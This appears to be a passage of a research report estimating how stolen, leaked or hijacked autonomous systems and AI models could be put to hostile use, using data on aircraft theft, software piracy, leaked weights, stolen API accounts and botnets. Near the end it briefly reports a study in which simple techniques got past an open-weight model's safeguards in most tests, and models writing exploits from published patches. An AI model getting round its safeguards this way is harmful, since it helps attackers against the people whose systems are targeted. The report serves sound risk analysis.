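On 25 May 2003 a Boeing 727 took off from Luanda, Angola, without clearance. Its lights were off, as was its transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to controllers. Nobody has found it. The two men known to have boarded were Ben Padilla, an American flight engineer and mechanic, and his helper, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The 727 That Vanished*. An aircraft dealer had hired Padilla to recover the plane from a failed business deal. Padilla had only a private pilot's licence, his helper could not fly, and a 727 normally needs a trained crew of three, so somebody else may have been flying it. The general who then commanded US forces in the Horn of Africa recalled three theories: insurance fraud, theft on behalf of "unsavory characters", and terrorism. American commanders considered moving fighter jets to Djibouti. No known attack followed,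 but nobody can say why without finding the aircraft. It may have crashed in the Atlantic soon after take-off.

The man who stole an airliner at Seattle in August 2018 was a 28-year-old ground worker for Horizon Air. Euronews (2018) reported that he had valid credentials for the area where the plane was parked. James (2018) reported for the radio station KNKX that he had no formal flight training but had searched online for instructional videos, and that his job had taught him to tow the plane and use its auxiliary power unit. He flew loops and stunts for more than an hour with F-15 fighters in pursuit, then deliberately crashed on a small island. The medical examiner ruled it a suicide, and the FBI found neither a link to terrorism nor a clear motive. The fighters had not stopped him while he flew near a large city, so the harm was limited mainly because he did not aim at anyone.

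In September 2022, a worker who fuelled aircraft in Tupelo, Mississippi, stole a twin-engine King Air, called the emergency number and threatened to crash into a Walmart. El-Bawab (2022), in *Man who threatened to crash plane into Tupelo Walmart dies in federal custody*, describes how police cleared the shop and negotiators persuaded him to land. He had taken some flying lessons but had no licence and did not know how to land, so another pilot tried to guide him through it, according to Fox 5 DC's *Man who stole plane in Mississippi charged with making terroristic threats*. He broke off that landing and later came down in a soybean field, nearly out of fuel. The flight lasted more than four hours, which gave police and negotiators time to act.

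Unlike other thieves, military pilots who defect already know how to fly the aircraft they take. In 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew a MiG-25 fighter to Japan because he wanted to live in the West. American and Japanese specialists took the plane apart, studied it and returned it in crates. The Soviet Union lost secrets, but nobody used the aircraft in an attack.

Many more pilots flew out of Afghanistan in August 2021. An Uzbek official confirmed the arrival of 46 aircraft and 585 airmen and soldiers, according to Air Force Magazine's *25% of Afghan Air Force Fled, Remainder in Disarray, Sources Say*. Yasin Zia, a former Afghan army chief, told The Intercept (2022) that he and other commanders had ordered the flights, partly to save the pilots' lives, so this may not have been the mass defection it resembles. Either way, the pilots kept those aircraft away from the Taliban.

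The Taliban got much of what remained of the Afghan air fleet. At the end of July 2021, Afghanistan had 162 American-supplied aircraft, 131 of them usable, according to a US inspector general's figures quoted by the Pakistani newspaper The News. American forces disabled 73 aircraft before leaving Kabul, although Defense Daily's *Demilitarization of 73 Aircraft in Kabul May Have Involved 8 Types* suggests that these may have included State Department helicopters. By May 2023 the Taliban had about 50 working planes and helicopters, according to an analyst quoted by RFE/RL.

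Cunningham and Windrem's *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force?* reports that nearly 25% of military aircraft ended up abroad. If the 46 in Uzbekistan were about a quarter of the fleet, about 140 stayed behind, and 50 working aircraft would be a little over a third of those. The usable share was probably lower, because the Taliban had also revived Soviet-era transports that the previous government had retired.

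A shortage of pilots kept some intact aircraft on the ground. *Far From Finished* (Mitzer, Müller and Oliemans, 2022) reports that the Taliban captured two intact A-29 light attack planes but could not fly them, because every qualified pilot had apparently fled or gone into hiding. The Taliban publicly asked the pilots to come back. Sabotage and lack of maintenance did not ground aircraft as permanently as outsiders had expected. At least six Black Hawk helicopters were still flying in late 2022, though many had expected them to last only a few months. In 2025 the Taliban partly restored more of the Black Hawks that American forces had disabled, according to Militarnyi's *Taliban Restored Mi-17 and MD-530 Helicopters*.

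Famous cases don't represent ordinary theft well, but the Congressional Research Service's review also suggests that harm on the ground is rare. American accident records show fewer than two suspected suicides a year in general aviation aircraft between 1962 and 2007, and none of them killed anyone on the ground. One of the pilots crashed a stolen plane on the White House lawn in 1994. A typical light aircraft can carry less than 1,000 pounds, including fuel and people, while the truck bomb at Oklahoma City held about 5,000 pounds of explosives, so someone planning a bombing would often gain little from stealing a small plane.

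### Why so few people steal aircraft

Physical security explains little of the low rate of aircraft theft. *Aircraft Theft* (Wood, 1982), an article in the FBI's law enforcement bulletin, calls aircraft relatively easy to steal for someone who can fly and knows airport procedures, because a thief can start one without keys. In 2005, burglars broke into 68 aircraft, six times as many as thieves flew away. AOPA's *Yoink* describes one man who stole radios and navigation equipment at more than 40 airports between 2019 and 2024, and another who took 19 devices from a flying club's unlocked planes in about half an hour. Both men reached the cockpit but left the aircraft behind. Fences could not have done much to prevent the thefts in Seattle and Tupelo, because the thieves had jobs that gave them access.

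The need for a pilot could be a much bigger obstacle. The United States has fewer than 1 million active pilots, according to Jalopnik's *Plane Stolen Twice In One Week Begs The Question*, and roughly 240 million licensed drivers. If the theft rate were proportional to the number of people who can operate the machine, the rate for aircraft would be less than 1/240 of the rate for cars. It was about 1/45 in 2005, so the shortage of pilots is large enough to account for the whole gap. But aircraft thefts fell by eight-ninths between 1995 and 2007, and the number of pilots did not fall nearly that much, so something else must affect the rate too.

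A licence is also a crude measure of skill. Neither the Seattle thief nor the Tupelo thief had one, but both took off. Landing safely takes more training, which matters to smugglers and resellers but not to someone who intends to crash.

Demand from drug traffickers may explain some of the change in thefts over time. Wood linked the rise around 1982 to drug smuggling. AVweb's *Crime Institute Warns Of Enhanced Threat Of Aircraft Theft* reports a similar effect after Mexican officials cracked down on drug flights and traffickers wanted stolen aircraft to replace the ones they had lost. Ordinary thieves have few buyers like these, and a plane is harder to hide than its radios.

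The evidence on how well stolen aircraft are tracked is mixed. In October 2005 a 22-year-old copilot took a business jet from Florida and flew friends more than 300 miles to Georgia, passing close to several cities, without arousing suspicion. Pilots flying by sight below 18,000 feet usually didn't need to file a flight plan or contact controllers. More recently, someone stole the same small Cessna twice in a week in southern California. The owner got it back both times, but the police had not identified a suspect in either theft. Recovering a machine limits how long a thief has it, but may do little to deter someone who wants it only briefly.

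### What autonomy would change

Software does the flying in an autonomous aircraft, so in principle many more people could steal one, and more of the stolen aircraft would work for their new holders. The attacker would not have to be on board, so an attack would not require someone willing to die.

The argument about use is the better supported of the two. The Taliban had intact A-29s and airfields to fly them from, but no crews. Software that could fly the aircraft would have removed that obstacle, although the Taliban would still have needed weapons, fuel and mechanics.

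The car theft rate gives a rough sense of how much theft could increase. A fleet of 10 million machines would lose about 500 a year at the 2005 aircraft rate and about 22,000 at the car rate. The higher figure assumes that autonomous aircraft would also become as easy to hide and sell as cars, and removing the pilot would not make them so. Losses could still exceed 22,000, because a machine that can travel by itself might be easier to steal than a parked car.

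The thief would still have to reach the machine or its controls, keep it from being found, and maintain it. Maintenance matters most for the largest systems, and RUSI gives the cost of upkeep as one reason the most specialised autonomous weapons are unlikely to spread beyond the wealthiest states. Autonomy may also make theft harder. A human pilot can fly a hot-wired plane, but a machine that accepts orders only from an authorised account is useless to a thief who cannot get into the account or replace the software. A thief who can do either may not need to know how to fly.

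Attackers also need skills other than flying. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that war zones teach practical knowledge that openly available AI can't supply, such as how to use drones under real conditions and evade countermeasures. They say the knowledge that has spread from these wars so far is human skill, not AI. They expect more capable AI agents to make attacks easier to plan and carry out, but think physical obstacles will still limit their severity. Software that flies a stolen drone would therefore remove the need for one skill but not for others, at least until AI can also do more of the planning.

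### Drones, delivery robots and driverless cars

The evidence on drones consists mostly of individual captures. Mitzer and colleagues list ScanEagles (small American surveillance drones) in Taliban service, but give their number as unknown. They also list commercial drones, some armed with mortar bombs. Since the Taliban could already arm commercial drones, the captured ScanEagles probably added more to its surveillance than to its ability to attack.

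A single capture can matter more if the captor copies the design. In 2011 Iran obtained a largely intact American RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone, and later displayed what it called copies. In 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officials described as based on the RQ-170. It is uncertain how closely the copies match the original's performance. The formula for effective hostile units would include the RQ-170 as one diverted unit but leave out every aircraft Iran built from what it learned. Reverse engineering therefore needs its own estimate, based on how much the captor's factories can produce and how much sooner the captured unit let them produce a working design.

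In Ukraine, both armies recover enemy drones, repair some to fly again and take others apart for components or technical intelligence. Neither appears to publish a total. Capture and reuse rates can't be calculated from production figures, because they depend on how many drones came down intact and how many of those flew again. To illustrate with invented percentages, if 10% of 8 million FPV drones a year landed unexploded and the enemy reused 1% of those, 8,000 drones would be reused each year. If both percentages were three times too high, the number would be about 900, and if both were three times too low, it would be 72,000.

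Drones that go missing from military supply are also hard to count, because armies do not appear to publish both the number missing from their depots and the number they hold. The rates at which guns go missing from similar kinds of custody remain the best available substitute.

Operators of delivery robots and driverless taxis do not appear to publish thefts alongside fleet sizes, so outsiders cannot calculate a theft rate. For private driverless cars, the 0.22% theft rate for ordinary cars is a better starting point than the 0.1% rate for civilian guns. It is less suitable for taxis and delivery robots, which their operators can track. A thief may also be unable to control one, but could still sell its battery, sensors and other parts. Thefts for parts should raise the diversion rate but lower the share of diverted systems that are usable, because the thief does not gain a working autonomous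 system.

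## Software piracy, leaked AI models and stolen accounts

Theft rates for guns, aircraft and cars can't be applied to AI agents, because a thief can copy an agent and leave the original in place. An inventory check would show nothing missing, and one leaked copy can be duplicated for any number of other users.

### What limits copied agents

A physical weapon that has escaped control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, which limits the damage it can do. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that software agents can replicate without any of these. They are mainly worried about armed forces losing control of their own agents, but agents copied by a thief can replicate in the same way. Both are still limited by the computers available to run them.

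Suppose a leaked AI model needs eight AI chips for each running copy, and a group with 800 chips obtains it. The group can run 100 copies, or 100 agents if each copy runs one, regardless of how many copies the lawful owner runs. Applying a diversion rate of 0.1% would wrongly predict one hostile agent if the owner runs 1,000 copies and 10,000 if the owner runs 10 million.

Eight chips is a plausible number for a large model. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). At half a byte per parameter, the model needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory, and eight chips with 192 gigabytes each hold 1,536. At one byte per parameter, it would need at least 15 chips, and the group could run only 53 copies instead of 100. But one running copy can usually handle many requests at once. If each copy served 20 agents (an invented figure), 100 copies would support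 2,000. The number of hostile agents therefore depends on how many chips each holder has, how many chips each copy needs, and how many agents each copy can serve.

The hardware limit also loosens with time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year (*Open-weight models*). Access to chips for the largest models is very uneven, although a group with no chips can rent them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

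Anyone who rents is limited by what they can pay. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated attack against a company network. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long run at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models. At those prices, $10,000 would pay for about 220 runs of GLM-5.2 or 8,400 of DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far into the network, so more runs would not necessarily do more damage.

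The operator's skill also matters. The simulated attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a stronger American model until step 11 and then stalled. An operator who knew how to get past that step could do more with the same 100 copies than a novice could.

### How much software people copy

The best-known measurements of software copying come from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies. BSA's *Software Management* (2018) estimates that 37% of the software installed on personal computers worldwide in 2017 was unlicensed. The last column of the table is calculated from the 2017 rates.

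| Country | Unlicensed share, 2011 | Unlicensed share, 2017 | Unlicensed copies per licensed copy, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19% | 15% | 0.2 |
| Japan | 21% | 16% | 0.2 |
| India | 63% | 56% | 1.3 |
| Russia | 63% | 62% | 1.6 |
| China | 77% | 66% | 1.9 |
| Ukraine | 84% | 80% | 4 |
| Libya | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| World | 42% | 37% | 0.6 |

Libya had nine unlicensed copies of software for every licensed one. Unlicensed copies can outnumber licensed ones because people can easily copy a program, whereas thieves can't steal more rifles than an army owns.

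BSA's *Methodology* describes how its research partner, the market research firm IDC, estimated the number of unlicensed programs rather than counting pirated copies directly. IDC multiplied the number of computers that received software during the year by the average number of programs on each, then subtracted the number of licensed programs, which it estimated by dividing software revenue by an average price. It took the average number of programs per computer from surveys in 32 countries and, for countries outside the survey, assigned a number based on similar countries.

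This method is least reliable where piracy is low. Suppose IDC estimates that 100 programs are installed and 85 are licensed, a piracy rate of 15%. If the true number installed is 95, the true rate is 10.5%, so an error of about 5% in the installed count inflates the piracy rate by more than 40%. With 10 licensed programs out of 100, as in Libya, the same error raises the rate only from 89.5% to 90%.

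A similar dispute arose over Canada, where the rate is low. IDC explained that in mature markets the number of programs per computer is stable, and that rates depend more on conditions such as computer shipments and "volume licensing errors". The law professor Michael Geist (2009) read this as an admission that the year's Canadian figure was a guess. The licensing errors are also a reason not to treat the rates as measures of theft. If a firm pays for 80 copies of a program and installs 100, it adds 20 to BSA's count, but nobody outside the firm has gained anything.

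Critics have objected more strongly to the money figures. Techdirt's *A Detailed Explanation Of How The BSA Misleads With Piracy Stats* (2008) objected that BSA counted every unlicensed copy as a lost sale, although many users would have chosen something cheaper or free. According to Public Knowledge's *Federal Researchers Point to Problems With Piracy Numbers*, GAO found that this assumption holds only in some situations. Techdirt's *Research Director Of BSA Study Admits BSA Is Misleading The Public* reports that the research director behind one BSA study put lost sales at about 10% of copied software. BSA's 2018 report put the "commercial value" of unlicensed software at $46.3 billion, so lost sales would be about $4.6 billion if the 10% still applied.

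The same correction applies to hostile use. An attacker who copies a tool adds little harm if a free one would have served him almost as well. The copy may also be worse than the original. BSA, a software industry group with an interest in a high number, puts the chance of encountering malware when obtaining unlicensed software at 29%.

No newer worldwide survey seems to exist. In November 2025, BSA's methodology page still gave 2017 as the survey year.

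### What moving software online did to piracy

The worldwide software piracy rate fell from 43% in 2013 to 37% in 2017, while software increasingly moved to online services. IDC estimated that these services delivered 22% of software functionality by 2017. It attributed roughly 60% of the fall since 2015 to better compliance and some of the rest to falling computer sales, but gave no separate figure for the move online.

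Part of the fall could come from new paid subscriptions, because BSA's survey counts online services that replace programs on a personal computer. If people have 100 programs, 43 of them unlicensed, and then take out 16 paid subscriptions, the rate drops from 43% to 37% even though nobody has deleted a pirated copy.

Customers can't copy a program that runs only on the vendor's servers, because they never receive it. They can still share a password, and a thief can steal one. The leading closed AI models work this way. Thieves can either break into the company and take the model itself, or get into an account and use the model on the company's computers.

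### Leaked hacking tools

Most unlicensed copies harm nobody except perhaps the vendor, but a few leaked programs have done enormous damage. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that researchers widely attribute to the US National Security Agency. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

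The WannaCry worm used EternalBlue in May 2017 to spread from computer to computer, locking files and demanding payment. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries. In England, the National Audit Office found that it affected at least 81 of 236 hospital and other health service trusts. WannaCry also halted payments at PetroChina's petrol stations. BSA describes an attack that did the same, and cites the security firm F-Secure's view that unlicensed software widened the damage in China. Users of pirated copies were less likely to have the patch.

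NotPetya followed in June 2017, starting in Ukraine and spreading to companies around the world. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. EternalBlue caused only part of that damage, because NotPetya also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to reach others. Western governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. Both states already had capable hackers, so the leak's added harm was smaller than the total damage, though nobody can say by how much.

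One leak supplied everyone, so the damage depended on how many computers still had the flaw, not on how many copies the agency held. The tools probably also got out another way. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of some of the same tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have captured them by observing an American attack, which is a risk whenever someone uses a software weapon on an enemy's network.

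Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that security testers use to imitate an intruder who has already entered a network. Criminals use cracked copies for real intrusions, often before they deploy ransomware. In 2023 its maker, Fortra, obtained a US court order against servers running cracked copies, together with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that shares security information among health organisations. In June 2024 an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries. Europol said the providers had taken down 593 of them, or 86%, by the end of the week.

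Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it saw in use had fallen by 80% in two years. This is Fortra's own count, and although the campaign removed servers, criminals still have the cracked files. Some attackers had also moved to other tools, including Sliver, which is free. The number of intrusions may therefore have fallen by much less than 80%.

### Leaked AI models

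In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights (the trained parameters) on the anonymous forum 4chan. Within days a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop, so the chip limit hardly mattered for that version. Meta let anyone download the successor, Llama 2, in July 2023, so whatever harm the leak added, it gave people a head start of less than five months.

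In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu, and the French company Mistral confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of its older models. Mistral's chief executive blamed the leak on an employee of a customer with early access.

LLaMA leaked after Meta had sent it to outside researchers, and Miqu leaked after Mistral had given it to a customer. These cases show that the risk of a leak depends more on the number of people with access to the weights than on the number of users. The public learned of both leaks because someone posted the files. An intelligence service that stole a model would have every reason to keep the theft secret, so the public cases are a minimum and can't be used to estimate a yearly leak rate.

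### Stolen and fraudulent accounts

Someone who steals an account needs no chips of his own, because the agents run on the provider's chips and the victim pays the bill. But he has to stay within the account's usage limits, and the provider can watch what he does and shut him out.

The security company Group-IB reported in 2023 that it had found saved ChatGPT logins on 101,134 devices infected with password-stealing malware over the year to May. The bank UBS had estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users in January 2023. The ratio is about 0.1%, the same as the Small Arms Survey's yearly rate for civilian guns. The match is probably a coincidence. Group-IB counted only stolen data that had reached criminal markets, and the number of users was changing fast. The malware also collects every password on a device, so many of the thieves may have had no interest in ChatGPT, just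 as many burglars who take a gun were not looking for one.

Keys that let programs call an AI model directly are more useful for running agents. In 2024, Sysdig, another security company, described thieves who used stolen cloud credentials to access AI models. It estimated that a victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day. That December, Microsoft sued a group it accused of using customers' stolen keys to get into its AI services and selling access to others. Neither company published both the number of stolen keys and the number in lawful use, so outsiders can't calculate a diversion rate.

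The largest published count of fraudulent accounts concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, an average of about 670 per account. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It did not say how many accounts it had in total, so the fraudulent share cannot be calculated here either.

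The share of accounts would be a poor measure of the loss. Shutting all 24,000 accounts would not retrieve the outputs, and a company that has trained a model on those outputs keeps whatever the model learned. Distillation therefore gives the company a permanent gain from temporary access, although the new model is an imperfect imitation of the original. Distillation is also slow and expensive for anyone who only wants to run a few hostile agents, because they have to train their own model.

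### Whether open-weight models make theft matter less

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If such models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, someone who steals a closed model gets its capabilities only a few months early, so the added harm should be small.

Open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by six to seven months in October 2026, according to Lee and Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

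AISI's separate tests gave similar results. In July 2026, it put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated networks with no active defenders. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, did about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed Anthropic model from June.

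The gap is shorter for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public closed one on 3 December. Part of the difference may be deliberate. Maier reports that Moonshot measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) and reduced that ability before releasing the weights.

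Attackers can already do a lot with open-weight models, which they don't have to steal. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

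For many criminals, an open-weight model is a better choice than a stolen account. No provider can monitor it, and AISI notes that nobody can recall the copies once the weights are public. There is therefore much less reason to worry about stolen accounts, at least for tasks that open-weight models do well.

The objection is weaker for theft of the best models, because a gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3, then Moonshot's newest model, scored 32.2% on a test of hacking ability on which the top American models averaged 76.2%. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the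 strongest closed American models.

A few months' head start can also be what defenders need. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Someone who had stolen the model that month could have searched for the same flaws before they were fixed. Six months later, the best open-weight model still scored below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index (160 against 165).

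The lead could be longer if the thief took a model before its release. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company kept a model private for three months and open-weight models caught up six to seven months after release, a thief who took it at the start would be ahead for nine to ten months. A thief who took it five months after release would be ahead for only one or two.

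An estimate of added harm should therefore count a stolen model's advantage only until an open-weight model matches it. Total harm may still rise after that, because far more people can use the same abilities. Diversion may also affect how soon open-weight models catch up. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all publish open-weight models, and if Anthropic's accusation is right, fraudulent accounts helped to train some of these models.

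## Hijacking many connected machines through one flaw

A thief who copies an AI model needs computers to run it on, while someone who hijacks connected machines can use their owners' hardware. If the machines share a flaw, a factory-set password or an update channel, a single attacker may be able to take thousands of them in an afternoon. Yearly theft rates for guns or cars are therefore of little use in estimating the risk of a mass hijacking.

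### Two fleets with the same average loss

Losses vary far more from year to year when one flaw can expose a whole fleet than when units are stolen independently, even if the average loss is the same. If each of a million units has an independent 0.1% yearly chance of theft, the average loss is 1,000 units a year. The standard deviation, which measures how much the loss varies from year to year, is √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32. If the fleet instead faces only a 0.1% yearly chance that one flaw lets an attacker hijack every unit, the average loss is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is about 31,600, because the owner loses either nothing or a million units.

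The second risk is also much harder to measure. From one year of theft records, the first fleet's maker could usually estimate the theft rate to within about 6% of its true value. After a hundred years without a hijacking, the second fleet's maker could conclude only that the yearly chance of one was probably below 3%, thirty times the true figure. A maker therefore learns very little about this risk from its own clean record, and any estimate has to draw on the records of many fleets.

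Most real fleets fall in between. If the million units consist of ten equally common models with unrelated software, each with its own 0.1% chance of a hijacking per year, the average loss stays at 1,000 units a year. But the yearly chance of at least one hijacking rises from 0.1% to about 1%, and each hijacking takes 100,000 units instead of a million. That is an improvement if defenders could cope with 100,000 hostile machines but not with a million.

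### Botnets of household devices

The closest real-world evidence comes from botnets, networks of hijacked devices that an attacker controls. Many attackers use them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which the machines send so much traffic to one target that it can no longer serve its users.

In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked Mirai, the best-studied case, for seven months from August 2016. Mirai spread by trying a short list of factory-set passwords on cameras, video recorders and home routers. The shared flaw was therefore a bad practice common to dozens of manufacturers rather than a mistake in one product. Mirai infected almost 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, initially doubling every 76 minutes. It settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, briefly reached 600,000 in late November, and had fallen to about 100,000 by the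 end of February 2017.

In a 2018 presentation, Antonakakis and colleagues put the number of connected devices in 2016 at 6 to 9 billion. At its peak, Mirai had therefore infected about 1 device in 10,000 to 15,000, a far smaller share than the 1 in 1,000 civilian guns stolen each year. This is not very reassuring, because most connected devices were never vulnerable to Mirai, and the share must have been much higher among the models that were.

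In September 2016 Mirai hit Krebs on Security, a cybercrime journalist's website, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. That was 35 times the site's average attack. The French hosting company OVH reported attacks of more than 1,000 gigabits per second, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. If all 200,000 to 300,000 devices took part in the attack on Krebs, each sent only 2 or 3 megabits per second.

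An attacker who controls more machines can take down larger targets. The internet security company Cloudflare (2026) writes that 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a server or website, and that 100 gigabits per second can knock most unprotected data centres offline. At Mirai's rate per device, the smaller attack takes about 30 to 50 devices and the larger one about 30,000 to 50,000.

The most disruptive attack, in October 2016, was on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the right server for a web address. Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter all became hard to reach. Antonakakis and colleagues examined the commands and concluded that the attacker was probably targeting gaming services such as PlayStation, which used Dyn. The other companies were affected because they also used Dyn.

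No one person ever controlled all 600,000 devices. Mirai's source code became public in September 2016, and rivals soon built their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of control servers with no shared infrastructure, and saw operators attack one another's servers. Such competition limits how much one attacker can do, but it also means more people have the malware.

The botnets of 2025 and 2026 were larger. Aisuru appeared in late 2024, and in October 2025 its operators used it to start a second botnet, Kimwolf, according to Krebs on Security (2026). A home router normally shields the devices behind it from the internet, but Kimwolf reached those devices through a weakness in residential proxy services, which route paying customers' traffic through other people's home connections. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* counts 1.8 million infected devices, mainly Android TV boxes.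 Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* gives a range of one to four million infected devices for Aisuru and Kimwolf, and reports a record attack of 31.4 terabits per second in November 2025.

That attack was 50 times the size of the one on Krebs. Even if Aisuru had four million devices, it had at most 20 times as many as Mirai had in September 2016, so each device must have sent, on average, at least two and a half times as much traffic. Faster home connections are a likely reason. A given number of hijacked machines may therefore be able to do more damage as the machines and their connections improve.

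There is no good estimate of the total damage. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) covers four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had more than three million devices. It reports that some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars and that the operators sent at least 316,000 attack commands. Operators often repeat a command, and Mirai's 64,000 commands amounted to about 15,000 separate attacks. The same ratio would give about 75,000 attacks for these four botnets. If each attack cost the victim $10,000, the total would be $750 million, or about $250 per hijacked device. This is probably too high, because most DDoS attacks last only minutes and many targets pay for protection.

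The largest hijackings are less visible. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) describes more than 10 million devices that criminals had infected with pre-installed malware and used mainly for advertising fraud. In November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled another such network, XCPE. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes that the Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had intentionally built and run the backdoor. Videostrong sold access to criminals, who rented out the owners' internet connections. This business depends on owners not noticing the hijacking, so the hijackers have a reason to avoid visible harm.

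XCPE also shows that devices from different brands can run the same software. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the security firm Synthient found Videostrong's malware in boxes that another company sold under the MECOOL brand. The malware also turned up in karaoke machines and telehealth devices. A buyer who tried to spread the risk over several brands could have ended up with the same backdoor in all of them.

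The table compares these networks. The shares for 2025 and 2026 assume 20 to 30 billion connected devices, based on the 2018 presentation's forecast of about 30 billion by 2020. The counts may overlap, so adding them could count some devices twice.

| Botnet | Hijacked devices | Share of all connected devices | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 2016 (Antonakakis and colleagues) | 600,000 at its peak | 0.007–0.01% | DDoS attacks |
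| BadBox 2.0, 2025 (Google) | Over 10 million | 0.03–0.05% | Advertising fraud |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, 2026 (U.S. Justice Department) | Over 3 million | 0.010–0.015% | DDoS attacks, some with extortion |
| XCPE, 2026 (Krebs on Security) | Over 1.3 million | 0.004–0.007% | Renting out connections, advertising fraud |

The 2018 presentation also lists two earlier botnets, Carna with 420,000 devices in 2012 and BASHLITE with a million in 2015. If the four from 2026 count as one case, there were six hijackings of more than 400,000 devices in fifteen years, or one every two and a half years. The true frequency must be higher, because the list is incomplete. This frequency covers connected devices of every kind, so the chance for any one maker's products is much lower.

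### What takedowns achieved

On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against the four DDoS botnets. The American authorities seized internet domains and servers that the operators used to send commands. Cloudflare (2026) counts 251 attacks above 1 terabit per second in the third quarter, down from 805 in the second, and suggests the takedown may be part of the reason.

The timing doesn't fit this well. Cloudflare's figures for the first half of the year imply 130 such attacks in the first quarter, so the number rose sixfold in the three months after the takedown. The third quarter, though lower, still had almost twice as many as the first. Another method may explain some of the swing. Attackers can forge a victim's address and trick badly configured servers into sending the victim large replies, which takes far fewer hijacked devices. Attacks using one version of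 this method rose by 580% in the second quarter and almost stopped in the third.

Patching the flaw that Kimwolf used had a clearer effect. After Synthient published its research in January 2026, dozens of proxy companies patched their networks, and Kimwolf broke into much smaller pieces that were easier for network operators to handle. But others also learned the method from the research, and by March, according to Krebs on Security, several new botnets were using it and competing for the same vulnerable devices.

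Seizing the servers that control hijacked devices leaves the devices as vulnerable as before. Ten years after Mirai's code became public, Cloudflare still classified 57 petabytes of the attack traffic it blocked in August 2026 as Mirai. That was about a fifth of all the network-level attack traffic it blocked that quarter.

### Security flaws in robots

Like a hijacked camera, a hijacked robot can send network traffic and spy on a room, but it can also move. So far, most of the evidence that outsiders can take over robots comes from demonstrations by researchers.

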